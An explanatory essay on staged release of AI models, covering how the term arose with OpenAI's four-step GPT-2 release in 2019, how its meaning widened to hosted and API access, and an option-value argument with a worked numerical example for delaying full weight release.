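# Staged Release of AI Systems

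## What staged release means

Staged release means publishing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in steps. The developer first releases a weaker or more restricted version, studies how people use it, and then decides whether to release a stronger or less restricted one. The American company OpenAI named the practice in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Other developers applied the name more broadly, and by 2026 it commonly meant giving a small group of approved users access to a model before everyone else.

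Developers release AI models in stages because a trained model is hard to take back once others have it.

### What there is to release

A developer needs code, data and compute to make a model. The code specifies the model's structure and training procedure. The data are the examples the model learns from. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Compute means computing power, which includes the chips that do the calculations and the software and data centres that support them.

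A current AI model is a large network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets these weights. The model produces an output for an example (in GPT-2's case, a guess at the next word of a text), and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Training a leading model takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. Developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

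Training produces a file that holds the model's parameters, the numbers the model has learned. Nearly all of them are weights, so people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. They give a model's size as its parameter count. The smallest GPT-2 had 124 million parameters and the largest had about 1.5 billion. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of open releases.

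The file is expensive to make and nearly free to copy. Anyone who has it can run the model, given a large enough computer, and can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write reviews with a chosen star rating. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can also undo a model's safety training. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework with Z.ai, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights.

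A developer can also let people use a model without giving them its weights, usually through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on the developer's computers, and a customer's program sends requests and receives answers over the internet. The developer can log requests, limit their number, block some of them and close the customer's account. Publishing the weights for anyone to download is called open-weight release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists options ranging from secrecy to full openness: a model that no outsider can access, a model inside an app, an API, an API that also permits fine-tuning, downloadable weights, and weights together with the training data and code.

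The break in this series comes when the developer releases the model's weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a published model down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a fix, but it reaches only the users who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse that step.

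A developer that offers a model through an API can withdraw it after release. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic disagreed with the order and, by its own account, was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but neither fact made the models harder to disable. Developers also withdraw hosted models for more routine reasons. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced on 28 May 2026 the retirement of two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, which few people still used.

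Withdrawing a model has limits because users keep its outputs, and someone with enough of them can train another model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Weights can also leak or be stolen. Still, a developer can end new use of the model itself by closing its API, which isn't possible once the weights are public.

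### A definition

OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May 2019 update to its GPT-2 announcement, writing that it "involves the gradual release of a family of models over time." OpenAI's stated aim was to give people time to assess the models, discuss how they might affect society, and evaluate the effects of each stage before the next.

The quoted sentence on its own describes a timetable. The stated purpose supplies the part that makes the timetable worth having, and a definition should keep both. A release is staged if:

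- it has at least two steps;
- each step puts out a more capable version, or gives more access, than the step before;
- the developer has not settled the later step when it takes the earlier one, so that what it learns in between can still delay, change or cancel the later step.

GPT-2's release meets all of these conditions. When OpenAI published the second-largest version in August 2019, it planned to publish the largest within a few months, but said that a finding by one of its research partners, or malicious use of the version just released, could change the plan. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's closing account of the episode, likewise explains that the gaps between releases allowed time for risk analysis, and that findings from the smaller models informed decisions about the larger ones.

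Anyone can check the number of steps and their direction from published dates. It is much harder to establish whether the decision was open, because the dates could be the same even if the developer had made up its mind months earlier. The best evidence available to an outsider is an advance statement of what would stop the next step, or a step that the developer postponed. OpenAI's August statement is fairly weak evidence of this kind because it included no threshold for how much misuse would stop the next step.

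The definition is meant to leave open what changes from one step to the next. In *Staged release* (2024), a short post on what AI companies should do about the practice, Stein-Perlman writes that a developer can start with a weaker version, fewer users, or fewer features.

GPT-2 is the standard example of staging by version. OpenAI had trained the same design at four sizes, and the larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so it could roughly control how much capability it released by choosing which size to publish. Developers might also be able to withhold specific capabilities. Tse and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers confine selected capabilities to separate modules during training, so that a developer could publish the model without those modules. So far this has worked only at small scale.

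In staging by users, the developer gives more people access to the same model at each stage. Google describes starting with testing inside the company, then moving to trusted outside testers and then to a small portion of its customers, in a published account quoted in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index, which compares what AI developers disclose, counted seven developers that made their release stages public.

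A developer can also release features in stages. OpenAI's API for GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, started with plain questions and answers and added fine-tuning later. A developer can also hold back tools, such as web browsing or the ability to run programs, or cap how much compute the model may use on a single problem. That cap matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to extra computation at the time of use, so the same weights can make a weaker or stronger system depending on the cap.

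Features can be hard to hold back, however. Stein-Perlman suggested that developers first offer their most advanced models without fine-tuning and without powerful scaffolding, the extra software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. A reader replied that customers normally write the scaffolding themselves, so the developer can't withhold it. Another answered that a developer can still hinder scaffolding by offering the model only through its own interface at first, or by limiting the rate of requests and monitoring them. Both replies have merit, because a developer decides what its API accepts but has much less control over what customers build around the model's answers.

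All of this assumes that the developer keeps the weights private. Once they are public, anyone can use the model, fine-tune it, attach tools to it or run it for as long as they can afford. A developer that plans to publish weights at every stage can therefore vary only which version it releases. This largely explains why OpenAI defined the term in 2019 by "a family of models" and why the definition soon looked too narrow.

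### How the meaning widened

After GPT-2, large developers increasingly withheld their models' weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, surveyed systems made public between 2018 and 2022 and found that closed or limited access became more common after GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially those from big companies, tended to stay closed. Irene Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and was by then at Hugging Face.

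The survey sorted releases on a scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (people use the system through a website or an app), API, downloadable, and fully open. Many later discussions of release start from this scale, and it did much to replace the choice between "open" and "closed" with a range of options. The staged level fits the scale awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five describe what an outsider can do with a system at a given moment. A staged release may pass through several of those other levels.

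Staged release is more naturally treated as a series of moves along the scale than as a single position on it, as Solaiman's own examples show. Solaiman places GPT-2 at the staged level because of how OpenAI first released it, but notes that it might now count as downloadable. Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion was meant to go from hosted access to published weights in 2022, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version opened, ending the intermediate stage without a decision by the company.

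Solaiman also describes the stages as spread over "a predetermined amount of time". Read strictly, that would drop the requirement of an open decision, but a fixed timetable fits badly with the work to be done between stages, because the length of that work is so uncertain. It consists of monitoring malicious use and studying potential harms, and in the same passage Solaiman estimates that serious research of this sort takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

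Meanwhile, the term had begun to cover early access for selected individuals and organisations. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, used "staged release" for programmes in which a developer chooses who may try a model first. The developer can be accused of favouritism, and testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The survey therefore proposed that a neutral staged release board choose the testers. GPT-2's public stages raised neither concern, because anyone could download the small version.

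Stein-Perlman wrote in 2024 that, for models available only through an API, the term "has no precise definition". It loosely meant releasing a model narrowly at first and using that release to find and fix problems. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write technical standards, splits the idea into two entries. Under staged release of weights, a developer first offers the model through an API, to partners or to the public, and publishes the weights if it is confident that the risk is minimal. Under gradual release of access, the developer hosts the model while giving more users access, and can update it or shut it down at any point. Neither entry calls for a smaller version of the model, the feature that defined staged release in 2019.

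Later uses mostly follow one of these patterns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a staged strategy as release to progressively larger groups. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on the sexual misuse of video generators, recommends beta tests and fine-tuning through an API before a developer publishes the weights. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would start even earlier, releasing research papers and a description of the model's architecture first, then an API, and finally the weights.

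Early users of GPT-2 got a weaker model that they could keep permanently, whereas early users of a hosted system usually get access to the full model, which the developer can revoke. Evidence from a hosted stage is therefore about the same system that the developer may release more widely, and mistakes are easier to correct. But the evidence comes from people the developer has selected, who may not behave like the public.

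In a 2024 post, Stein-Perlman doubted that staged release was worth much at the time, because new models seldom went far beyond their predecessors. The post also argued that a developer that tested its models properly and monitored their use would gain little from adding stages. It made an exception for the point where fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. By the summer of 2026, some developers, including Z.ai, judged that they were close enough to that point in computer security to give selected defenders access first.

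### Practices that resemble it

In a partial release, the developer withholds part of a system and does not release it later. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 model and withheld the larger ones, along with the dataset and the training code. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. The release would have been partial if OpenAI had stopped there, but a second step in May made it staged. When a developer takes the first step, an observer often cannot tell whether the release will be partial or staged, and the developer may not know either.

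A fixed-date delay is closer to staged release. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that selected security partners would use it in controlled settings in the meantime, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues describe the sequence as vetted partners, then broader access and an API, then weights, with the last step taken only once the safety evaluations were complete.

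Releasing the weights "after two weeks" is a different rule from releasing them "after the evaluations are complete". Both rules give the same date if the partners find nothing alarming. If they find something alarming on the thirteenth day, only the rule that depends on the evaluations holds the weights back. Even that rule must also require the developer to act on the results, because a developer can complete an evaluation and ignore what it found. GLM-5.3 was certainly staged in form. Z.ai is best placed to know whether the decision was really still undecided, and the framework's description is partly its own, since three of its staff helped to write it. The question mattered most for the last step, because Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with the weights once they were released.

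It is also unclear whether Moonshot staged its release of Kimi K3, and there is less evidence to go on. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that hosted access opened on 16 July 2026 and the weights followed eleven days later. That gap alone doesn't show that the release was staged. It was staged only if problems with the hosted version could have led Moonshot to withhold the weights. Otherwise, the weights were just delayed.

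Fixed delays can still be useful. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the nine months of GPT-2's release would also let researchers prepare countermeasures and let the public grow warier of what it reads. This preparation needs only time, and a developer that announces a firm date provides it, perhaps more reliably than one that keeps its options open. But by committing to a date, the developer gives up the chance to act on bad news, which is the main reason to wait.

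Structured access concerns how people use a system, while staged release concerns when they get more of it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, defines structured access as controlled, arm's length interaction with an AI system in place of open distribution. The developer restricts what users can do and prevents them from modifying the system to get around the restrictions, typically by offering it through a monitored API. A developer can keep the same arrangement for years, in which case the release is not staged. Structured access can also serve as a stage in a release, and is convenient for this because the developer can see what users do and can withdraw access.

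Companies also use what they learn from one product to build the next, which people in the industry call iterative deployment. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data, but GPT isn't usually considered the first stage of GPT-2's release. In a staged release, by contrast, the developer already has a stronger system that it is holding back, or has released the system with restrictions it has yet to lift. The developer, or partners it trusts, can then study the withheld version while the public uses the released one. The distinction blurs for hosted models that a developer retrains every few weeks, because whether two versions are one system is partly a matter of taste.

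Price tiers, finally, give customers who pay more a more capable model or more computation when it runs. All the tiers are usually on sale at once, and their purpose is revenue. But a tier can also serve as a stage if the developer checks how its subscribers fare before opening the model to other customers. Google gives "Gemini Ultra users first" as an example of releasing to a small portion of its customers, and subscribers to an expensive plan are a convenient test group.

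### Three borderline cases

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 together with six smaller models that it had made by distillation. That August, OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in two sizes at the same time. Neither was a staged release, although both families came in a range of sizes, as GPT-2 did. Because every size came out at once, the developers could not use experience with the small models to decide whether to release the large one. They offered the smaller sizes so that people with modest computers could run a model.

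Suppose a company opens a new model to a tenth of its applicants and puts the others on a waiting list because it has too few servers. This release is rationed rather than staged, even though access grows in steps, because the company invites more people when new servers arrive, regardless of what the first users have done. Real waiting lists are often mixed, since a company short of servers may also want time to look for faults. A waiting list works as a stage if reports of serious misuse would stop the next batch of invitations even when servers are available, whatever the company's first reason for having the list.

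A company that publishes the weights of an old model after a successor has replaced it is a harder case to judge. By then the old model has been available through an API for a year or more, and the company has seen far more of its use than any short preview could show. If the company reviews that record and would keep the weights private if it looked bad, the release meets every condition for a staged release, however slow it was.

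More often, such a company probably opens the weights because the model no longer earns much, and the year of hosted use is a coincidence. In a third case, the company may have learned little from its own users but noticed that equally capable models are now free to download, so publishing one more adds little risk. OpenAI reasoned this way in May 2019, when it cited the ability of many other groups to train similar systems as one reason for releasing its second GPT-2 model. Such a release should count as staging because the decision depends on what happened in the interval, provided that the company was free to decide otherwise if other developers had made no progress.

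## OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019, machine-learning researchers normally posted their papers, put their code on GitHub and often released their trained models, so that colleagues could check the results and build on them. OpenAI departed from this custom with GPT-2, and some of its staff had been considering doing so for at least a year.

### Before the announcement

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, traces OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 in stages back to a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the report's contributors were academics at Oxford and Cambridge, and some worked at OpenAI. They focused on people who deliberately use AI to do harm, whereas earlier writers on the long-term dangers of AI had mostly worried about systems that might pursue goals their makers never intended.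 They pointed out that an attacker might struggle to get powerful computers or drones but could easily get software and papers, and that researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. They asked whether scientists should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons, but left the question open.

In April 2018 OpenAI adopted a charter of principles, in which it wrote that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI lab was publicly arguing this at the time.

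OpenAI was developing GPT-2 in 2018, and staff learned what it could do by experimenting with it. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled asking people whether they should worry about "deep fakes for text". Some told OpenAI not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. The model kept improving as it trained. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted the results to colleagues, noting which had come out on the first attempt. The samples alarmed them. This evidence was informal, and Cameron was recalling it a year or more later, but nobody had yet studied what a propagandist could do with such a model.

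OpenAI withheld the model partly for fear of misuse, but Cameron told Shevlane that doing so was also "a symbolic thing". The staff expected rapid progress and thought that researchers would be slow to change their habits. They thought that unless the field started changing its publication norms right away, even though doing so would look like a joke, it would not be ready in five years, when it would matter a great deal.

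Google researchers added some urgency in January 2019 when they wrote about Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others concluded that Google was close to the same capability and would release it in the usual way. Whoever announced first would have the best chance to shape the discussion.

A developer that wants to prevent harm has reason to hold back only a dangerous model. One that wants to practise holding models back is better off using a harmless one, because its mistakes will do little damage. OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2 because of the danger, but it also called the decision an experiment and urged the field to work out publication norms. Much of the later dispute arose because some people judged the release as an attempt to prevent harm and others judged it as practice.

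### Four stages in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. In the best-known sample, GPT-2 continued two human-written sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes as a news story, which included a plausibly named biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI feared that people would use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

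OpenAI published the smallest of its four GPT-2 models with a technical paper and code for generating text, but not the training data or training code. The small model came with a standard open-source licence that let anyone alter or sell the software, and a request that users act responsibly and label generated text as GPT-2's. Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce that request, so in practice users were restricted only by what OpenAI had withheld.

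OpenAI said in the announcement that it was not sure the decision was right, and that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give everyone else time to talk.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | As first stated | Published with the model | Weights still withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, code for generating text | The three larger models |
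| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a first analysis of how to detect the outputs | The two larger models |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | Report on the release so far, a legal agreement for sharing models | The largest model |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | None |

The two sets of figures describe the same models. OpenAI had corrected its parameter counts by August, but the old ones still appear in much of the literature, where "GPT-2 345M" and "GPT-2 355M" are the same model. The first model released had about 8% as many parameters as the last, the second had a little under a quarter, and the third had half.

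The release was less planned than the table suggests. In February, OpenAI had announced no later stages, and Shevlane thought it looked like a partial release until OpenAI called it a staged release in its May update. MIT Technology Review described the change as OpenAI revising its stance on withholding the full system.

OpenAI explained its May decision more fully than any of the others. It judged the second model riskier than the first but much less risky than the full one. Besides other groups' ability to train something similar, it had considered:

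- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, and how much human help the model needed;
- how soon others were likely to replicate and publish it;
- signs of actual use, along with experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe;
- demand for the model for good purposes, and the opinions of outside experts and others with a stake in the decision.

OpenAI did not rank these considerations and said it was still uncertain about some of them. The list is sensible, but an outsider could not have used it to predict the decision, since a developer with the same list could have waited until August or released everything at once.

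OpenAI was less systematic about releasing the data and training code than the weights. It released a portion of the dataset in May. In November it announced "code and model weights" for the largest model, but did not specify whether this included training code or mention the rest of the data.

### The research partnerships

OpenAI's other mechanism, also announced in May, was to share the two largest models with outside researchers while withholding them from the public. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's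 text after fine-tuning on specialised documents, and whether a detector built for one language model would work on another.

The partners signed a non-commercial agreement that barred them from using the model outside the agreed project or passing it on. Some received the model itself, and OpenAI could also offer partners a secure interface for generating text without access to the weights. In August OpenAI published the agreement so that other organisations could copy it.

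The partnerships let OpenAI learn about the full model without making it public, which it could not do by releasing the smaller models. But only four groups took part. Shevlane reports that in April a member of OpenAI's policy team had alarmed Cameron by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions. OpenAI's own staff ended up doing much of the research.

Some of those who asked for access also found the terms too narrow. A team at the University of Washington wanted to study machine-written disinformation but, according to its lead researcher, was offered only a demonstration version of the second- or third-largest model. The team could not change how the program chose each next word from the model's predictions. This mattered because OpenAI's method considered only the most likely words, which left a pattern that made the text easier to detect, and a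 competent propagandist would avoid that method. OpenAI's strict terms were meant to stop copies from spreading, but they gave the team a reason to build its own model, which it did.

An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin argued that AI researchers could help a great deal with detecting machine-written text but had no idea how someone might use it to topple a government in East Africa, whereas experts on disinformation did. OpenAI's choice of partners reflects this view, since two of the four studied people's behaviour rather than the model's.

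### The last stage

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November and said the purpose was to help people detect GPT-2's output. It reported that readers found the full model's text only marginally more credible than that of the largest model already public, which made it more inclined to release. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

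Its other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for several ideologies, and OpenAI did not think its detector was accurate enough to rely on alone. In August, OpenAI had said that research on how convincing people found such text made it more cautious. By November, similar research counted in favor of release, because OpenAI was now asking how much the last model would add to what anyone could already download. That is the right question for deciding on a last step, but it can also justify a long series of small steps whose combined effect nobody would have accepted at the start.

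By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said that it had nevertheless continued with its "original staged release plan" to give the field a test case of the whole process, though that plan dated only from May. Cameron also admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. OpenAI could still have refused to publish, but that would have kept very little from anyone, so the final stage was a better test of the procedure than of OpenAI's willingness to stop.

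### Was GPT-2 new enough to withhold?

Many academic researchers thought the staged release rested on an exaggeration. GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale, and one critic placed it "straight down the middle" of mainstream work on language. Another joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous perplexity record on a collection of Wikipedia articles by 0.8. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better.

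The figure was right. OpenAI reported 17.48, against an earlier best of 18.3. But on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6. How incremental GPT-2 looked depended heavily on the test, and none of these tests measured whether somebody could use the model to deceive people, which was OpenAI's concern.

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, answered the critics the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He agreed that there was no algorithmic leap, but argued that the hard part of a technology is often showing that something can be done at all. Laypeople who saw the samples were stunned, whatever the specialists thought. This is a good reply to the charge that GPT-2 was nothing special, but it raises a problem for OpenAI's strategy.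 If the demonstration was the important step, OpenAI made it public on the first day, and every capable group now knew that a larger model of the same kind would write much better.

Shevlane calls the underlying difficulty the identification problem. A developer that wants to slow the spread of a capability must first identify one that is risky and not yet widely available. Waiting achieves nothing if the capability is harmless or if everyone already has it.

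GPT-2 was an unusually good candidate by this standard, because machines were only just becoming able to write coherent text. Even so, it was hard to say exactly what was new about it. AI usually advances in small steps spread over many papers. The publishing system encourages this by giving most of the credit to a paper's first and last authors, so if fifty people spent three years on one large project, most of them would get little recognition. A model may be far better than those of five years earlier but only slightly better than last month's, so no single paper stands out as the one to withhold.

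Focusing on what is new about a model also distorts the discussion of risk. OpenAI concentrated on the risks of generating text because rival models such as Google's BERT were clearly worse at it. Language models can also sort, search and summarise text, which is useful for surveillance. Those uses may have deserved as much concern, but GPT-2 was at best slightly better at them than BERT, which was already public, so withholding GPT-2 would have protected hardly anyone. Staged release can address only the risk that a new model adds, not a serious danger that has built up gradually across many public models.

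A developer also has to solve the identification problem again at every stage, because a capability can stop being rare while the developer is still studying it. The second GPT-2 model was no longer unusual by May, nor the largest by November.

### Hype and access

Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, reports that some critics accused OpenAI of fear-mongering to attract attention, while others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, and some of them got to try GPT-2 before outside scientists could. That year it was also raising capital and moving away from being a non-profit. Some researchers also worried that if the public came to expect too much of AI and was then disappointed, funding for the whole field might dry up.

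Shevlane argues that a developer can hardly warn about a new capability without seeming to boast, because a capability powerful enough to create risk usually earns scientific credit too. University researchers already resented company labs for taking too much credit, and they took OpenAI's warning as another attempt to claim it. This explains why people would have accused OpenAI of boasting even if its warning had been sincere, but it does not show that the warning was sincere.

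Crootof, a law professor, accepted that organisations might use safety as a pretext for secrecy. One partial remedy, Crootof proposed, is for a developer that keeps its model private to disclose what the model can do and why it is being withheld, so that others can weigh the stated risk against the commercial advantage. OpenAI did much of this. It published test results, described its fears, and admitted that it had hand-picked the February samples, although it thought them fairly representative. Outsiders could not check that until May, when OpenAI released roughly 250,000 outputs for each model and setting. Releasing those outputs earlier would have revealed little and eased some of the suspicion.

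The complaint about access was harder to answer. Scientists share models partly so that others can verify published results, and in February nobody outside OpenAI could run the model the paper was mainly about. The people who build a large model also can't find all its abilities and faults by themselves. A postdoctoral researcher told Shevlane that people would understand a model's good and bad uses only if many of them could try it. A doctoral student agreed that open testing was valuable but said that if it shows that people can misuse the model, "at that point, it's too late".

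Howard made a more practical case for release. The most dangerous users were probably foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, and they could easily afford to train such a model themselves. OpenAI's restriction would mainly stop small organisations, including many that might build defences. Yet Howard also valued the delay of a couple of months or more before anyone else caught up. Computer-security researchers who find a flaw are expected to help people prepare before they publish the details, and Howard did not want AI researchers to adopt a lower standard. Howard's answer on whether OpenAI should release the full model was "Frankly, I don't know."

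That seems a fair response to the evidence available in February 2019. The argument about defences holds only if studying a model reveals how to counter its misuse, which is sometimes true. One academic researcher told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Open access did help people work on detectors for generated text, but somebody still had to persuade websites to use them.

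### The case for trying early

OpenAI argued that the staged release was useful practice even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. If AI systems were going to become hazardous, developers would need experience of withholding one, and mistakes would do less damage if they gained that experience early. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told Shevlane that he did not expect the direct effects of releasing the model to be very bad, but valued the staged release as an early attempt to make caution normal. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a defence published in The Gradient at the time, likewise argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

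An early trial may also make people less ready to believe the next warning if the model turns out to be harmless, as OpenAI's critics said. Cameron told Shevlane that the staff had expected a bad reception. They thought the experience was worth it, but they were using up some of the field's patience as well as their own.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. OpenAI explained that it had then expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden leap, for which it could only practise, but now expected a series of increasingly useful systems. Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 report, had worked on the GPT-2 release and since left the company. He accused it of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).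 He had grounds for complaint, because OpenAI wrote that it "initially didn't release the model", which is true of the full version but omits the small one that anybody could download on the day of the announcement.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), called the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which he ranked among the most important things it had figured out. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned against concluding that OpenAI had merely been silly without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

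The warning is sound, because GPT-2's apparent harmlessness counts against only one of OpenAI's two reasons. It suggests that the staff overestimated the immediate danger, but whether they were right to practise depends on what developers did with the experience. OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with its next language models. After the last GPT-2 release, it published no language model weights until gpt-oss in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

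## Option value: why leave the full release for later

Holding a model back to prevent harm, rather than just for practice, needs its own justification. Economists developed one in the 1970s for decisions about land. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer choose to keep the model private. If the developer may learn something useful by waiting, keeping that choice open has a value, which economists call option value.

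Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Full release is irreversible.
2. Nobody yet knows how much harm it will do.
3. Waiting brings relevant information about that harm.
4. The developer can still change its decision when the information arrives.
5. The delay costs less than the information is worth.

If all five hold, the developer should release less than the full system now and decide about the rest later. The developer need not believe that the system is probably dangerous or be unusually averse to risk.

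### From land to factories

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied projects that permanently damage the natural environment. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) reduced the problem to a simple choice between developing a tract of land now and preserving it for the time being. Development is permanent, and its future benefits will become known only in the next period.

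Analysts often replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average and compared the two choices, as Fisher admitted having done too. This undervalues preservation. An owner who has preserved the land can wait for the facts and then take the better course, but an owner who has developed it is stuck. In symbols, if P and D are the future benefits of preserving and developing, and E means the average over everything that might happen, then

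E[max(P, D)] ≥ max(E[P], E[D]).

Choosing after the facts are known is at least as good, on average, as choosing beforehand. The option value is the difference between the average results of the two, so it is never negative.

The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in 1974. He showed that people who expect to learn more before their later choices should choose a more reversible position today, which is now known as the irreversibility effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested this prediction on volunteers and found strong support for it.

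Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher illustrates it with a company considering a factory whose product may rise or fall in price next year. The usual rule is to build if the expected returns exceed the cost. But if the company waits a year, it can see what happens to the price and build only if it rises. The company is like an investor with a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists therefore call such opportunities real options.

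Fisher also pointed out that postponing a decision helps only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

The irreversibility effect can fail when people strongly resist shifting consumption between periods, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when a landowner can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it. Staged release is also partial, so how much to release first is a separate question from whether to wait.

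### A worked example

Suppose releasing a system in full would bring society a benefit of 100. The system has a 0.2 probability of being harmful, in which case release also causes a loss of 300. Releasing it now is worth 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40 on average, so a simple comparison of benefits and losses favours release.

The developer could instead begin with a limited stage, study the system, and then decide whether to release it fully. Suppose the delay cuts the benefit of full release to 90, a system the developer never releases is worth nothing, and the early stage itself does neither good nor harm.

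With a perfect test, the developer releases the system only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. A more realistic test might catch 70% of harmful systems and raise no false alarms. The chance that the system is harmful and the test misses it is then 6%, and releasing it in that case is worth 90 − 300 = −210. Waiting for this test is therefore worth 72 − 0.06 × 210 = 59.4.

Someone else may publish an equivalent system before the developer decides. Withholding then protects nobody, and society gets the delayed benefit (90) and the full risk (60), for a net value of 30. If this happens with probability q, waiting is worth 59.4 − 29.4q. Releasing now is worth 40, which is more than waiting once q exceeds about 0.66.

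| Choice | Average value to society |
|---|---|
| Release now | 40 |
| Wait, then release whatever happens | 30 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 72 |
| Wait for a test that catches 70% of harmful systems | 59.4 |
| The same, with an even chance that someone else publishes first | 44.7 |

Each way of waiting in the table is worth 30 + 42s(1 − q), where s is the share of harmful systems the test catches, q is the chance that someone else publishes first, and 42 is the most that testing can save. Waiting beats immediate release when s(1 − q) is more than about 0.24. Because the formula multiplies the test's quality by the chance of still being able to use its result, even a test that catches 90% of harmful systems isn't worth waiting for if there is a three-in-four chance that someone else will publish first. If that chance is one in ten, it is worth waiting for a test that catches only 30%.

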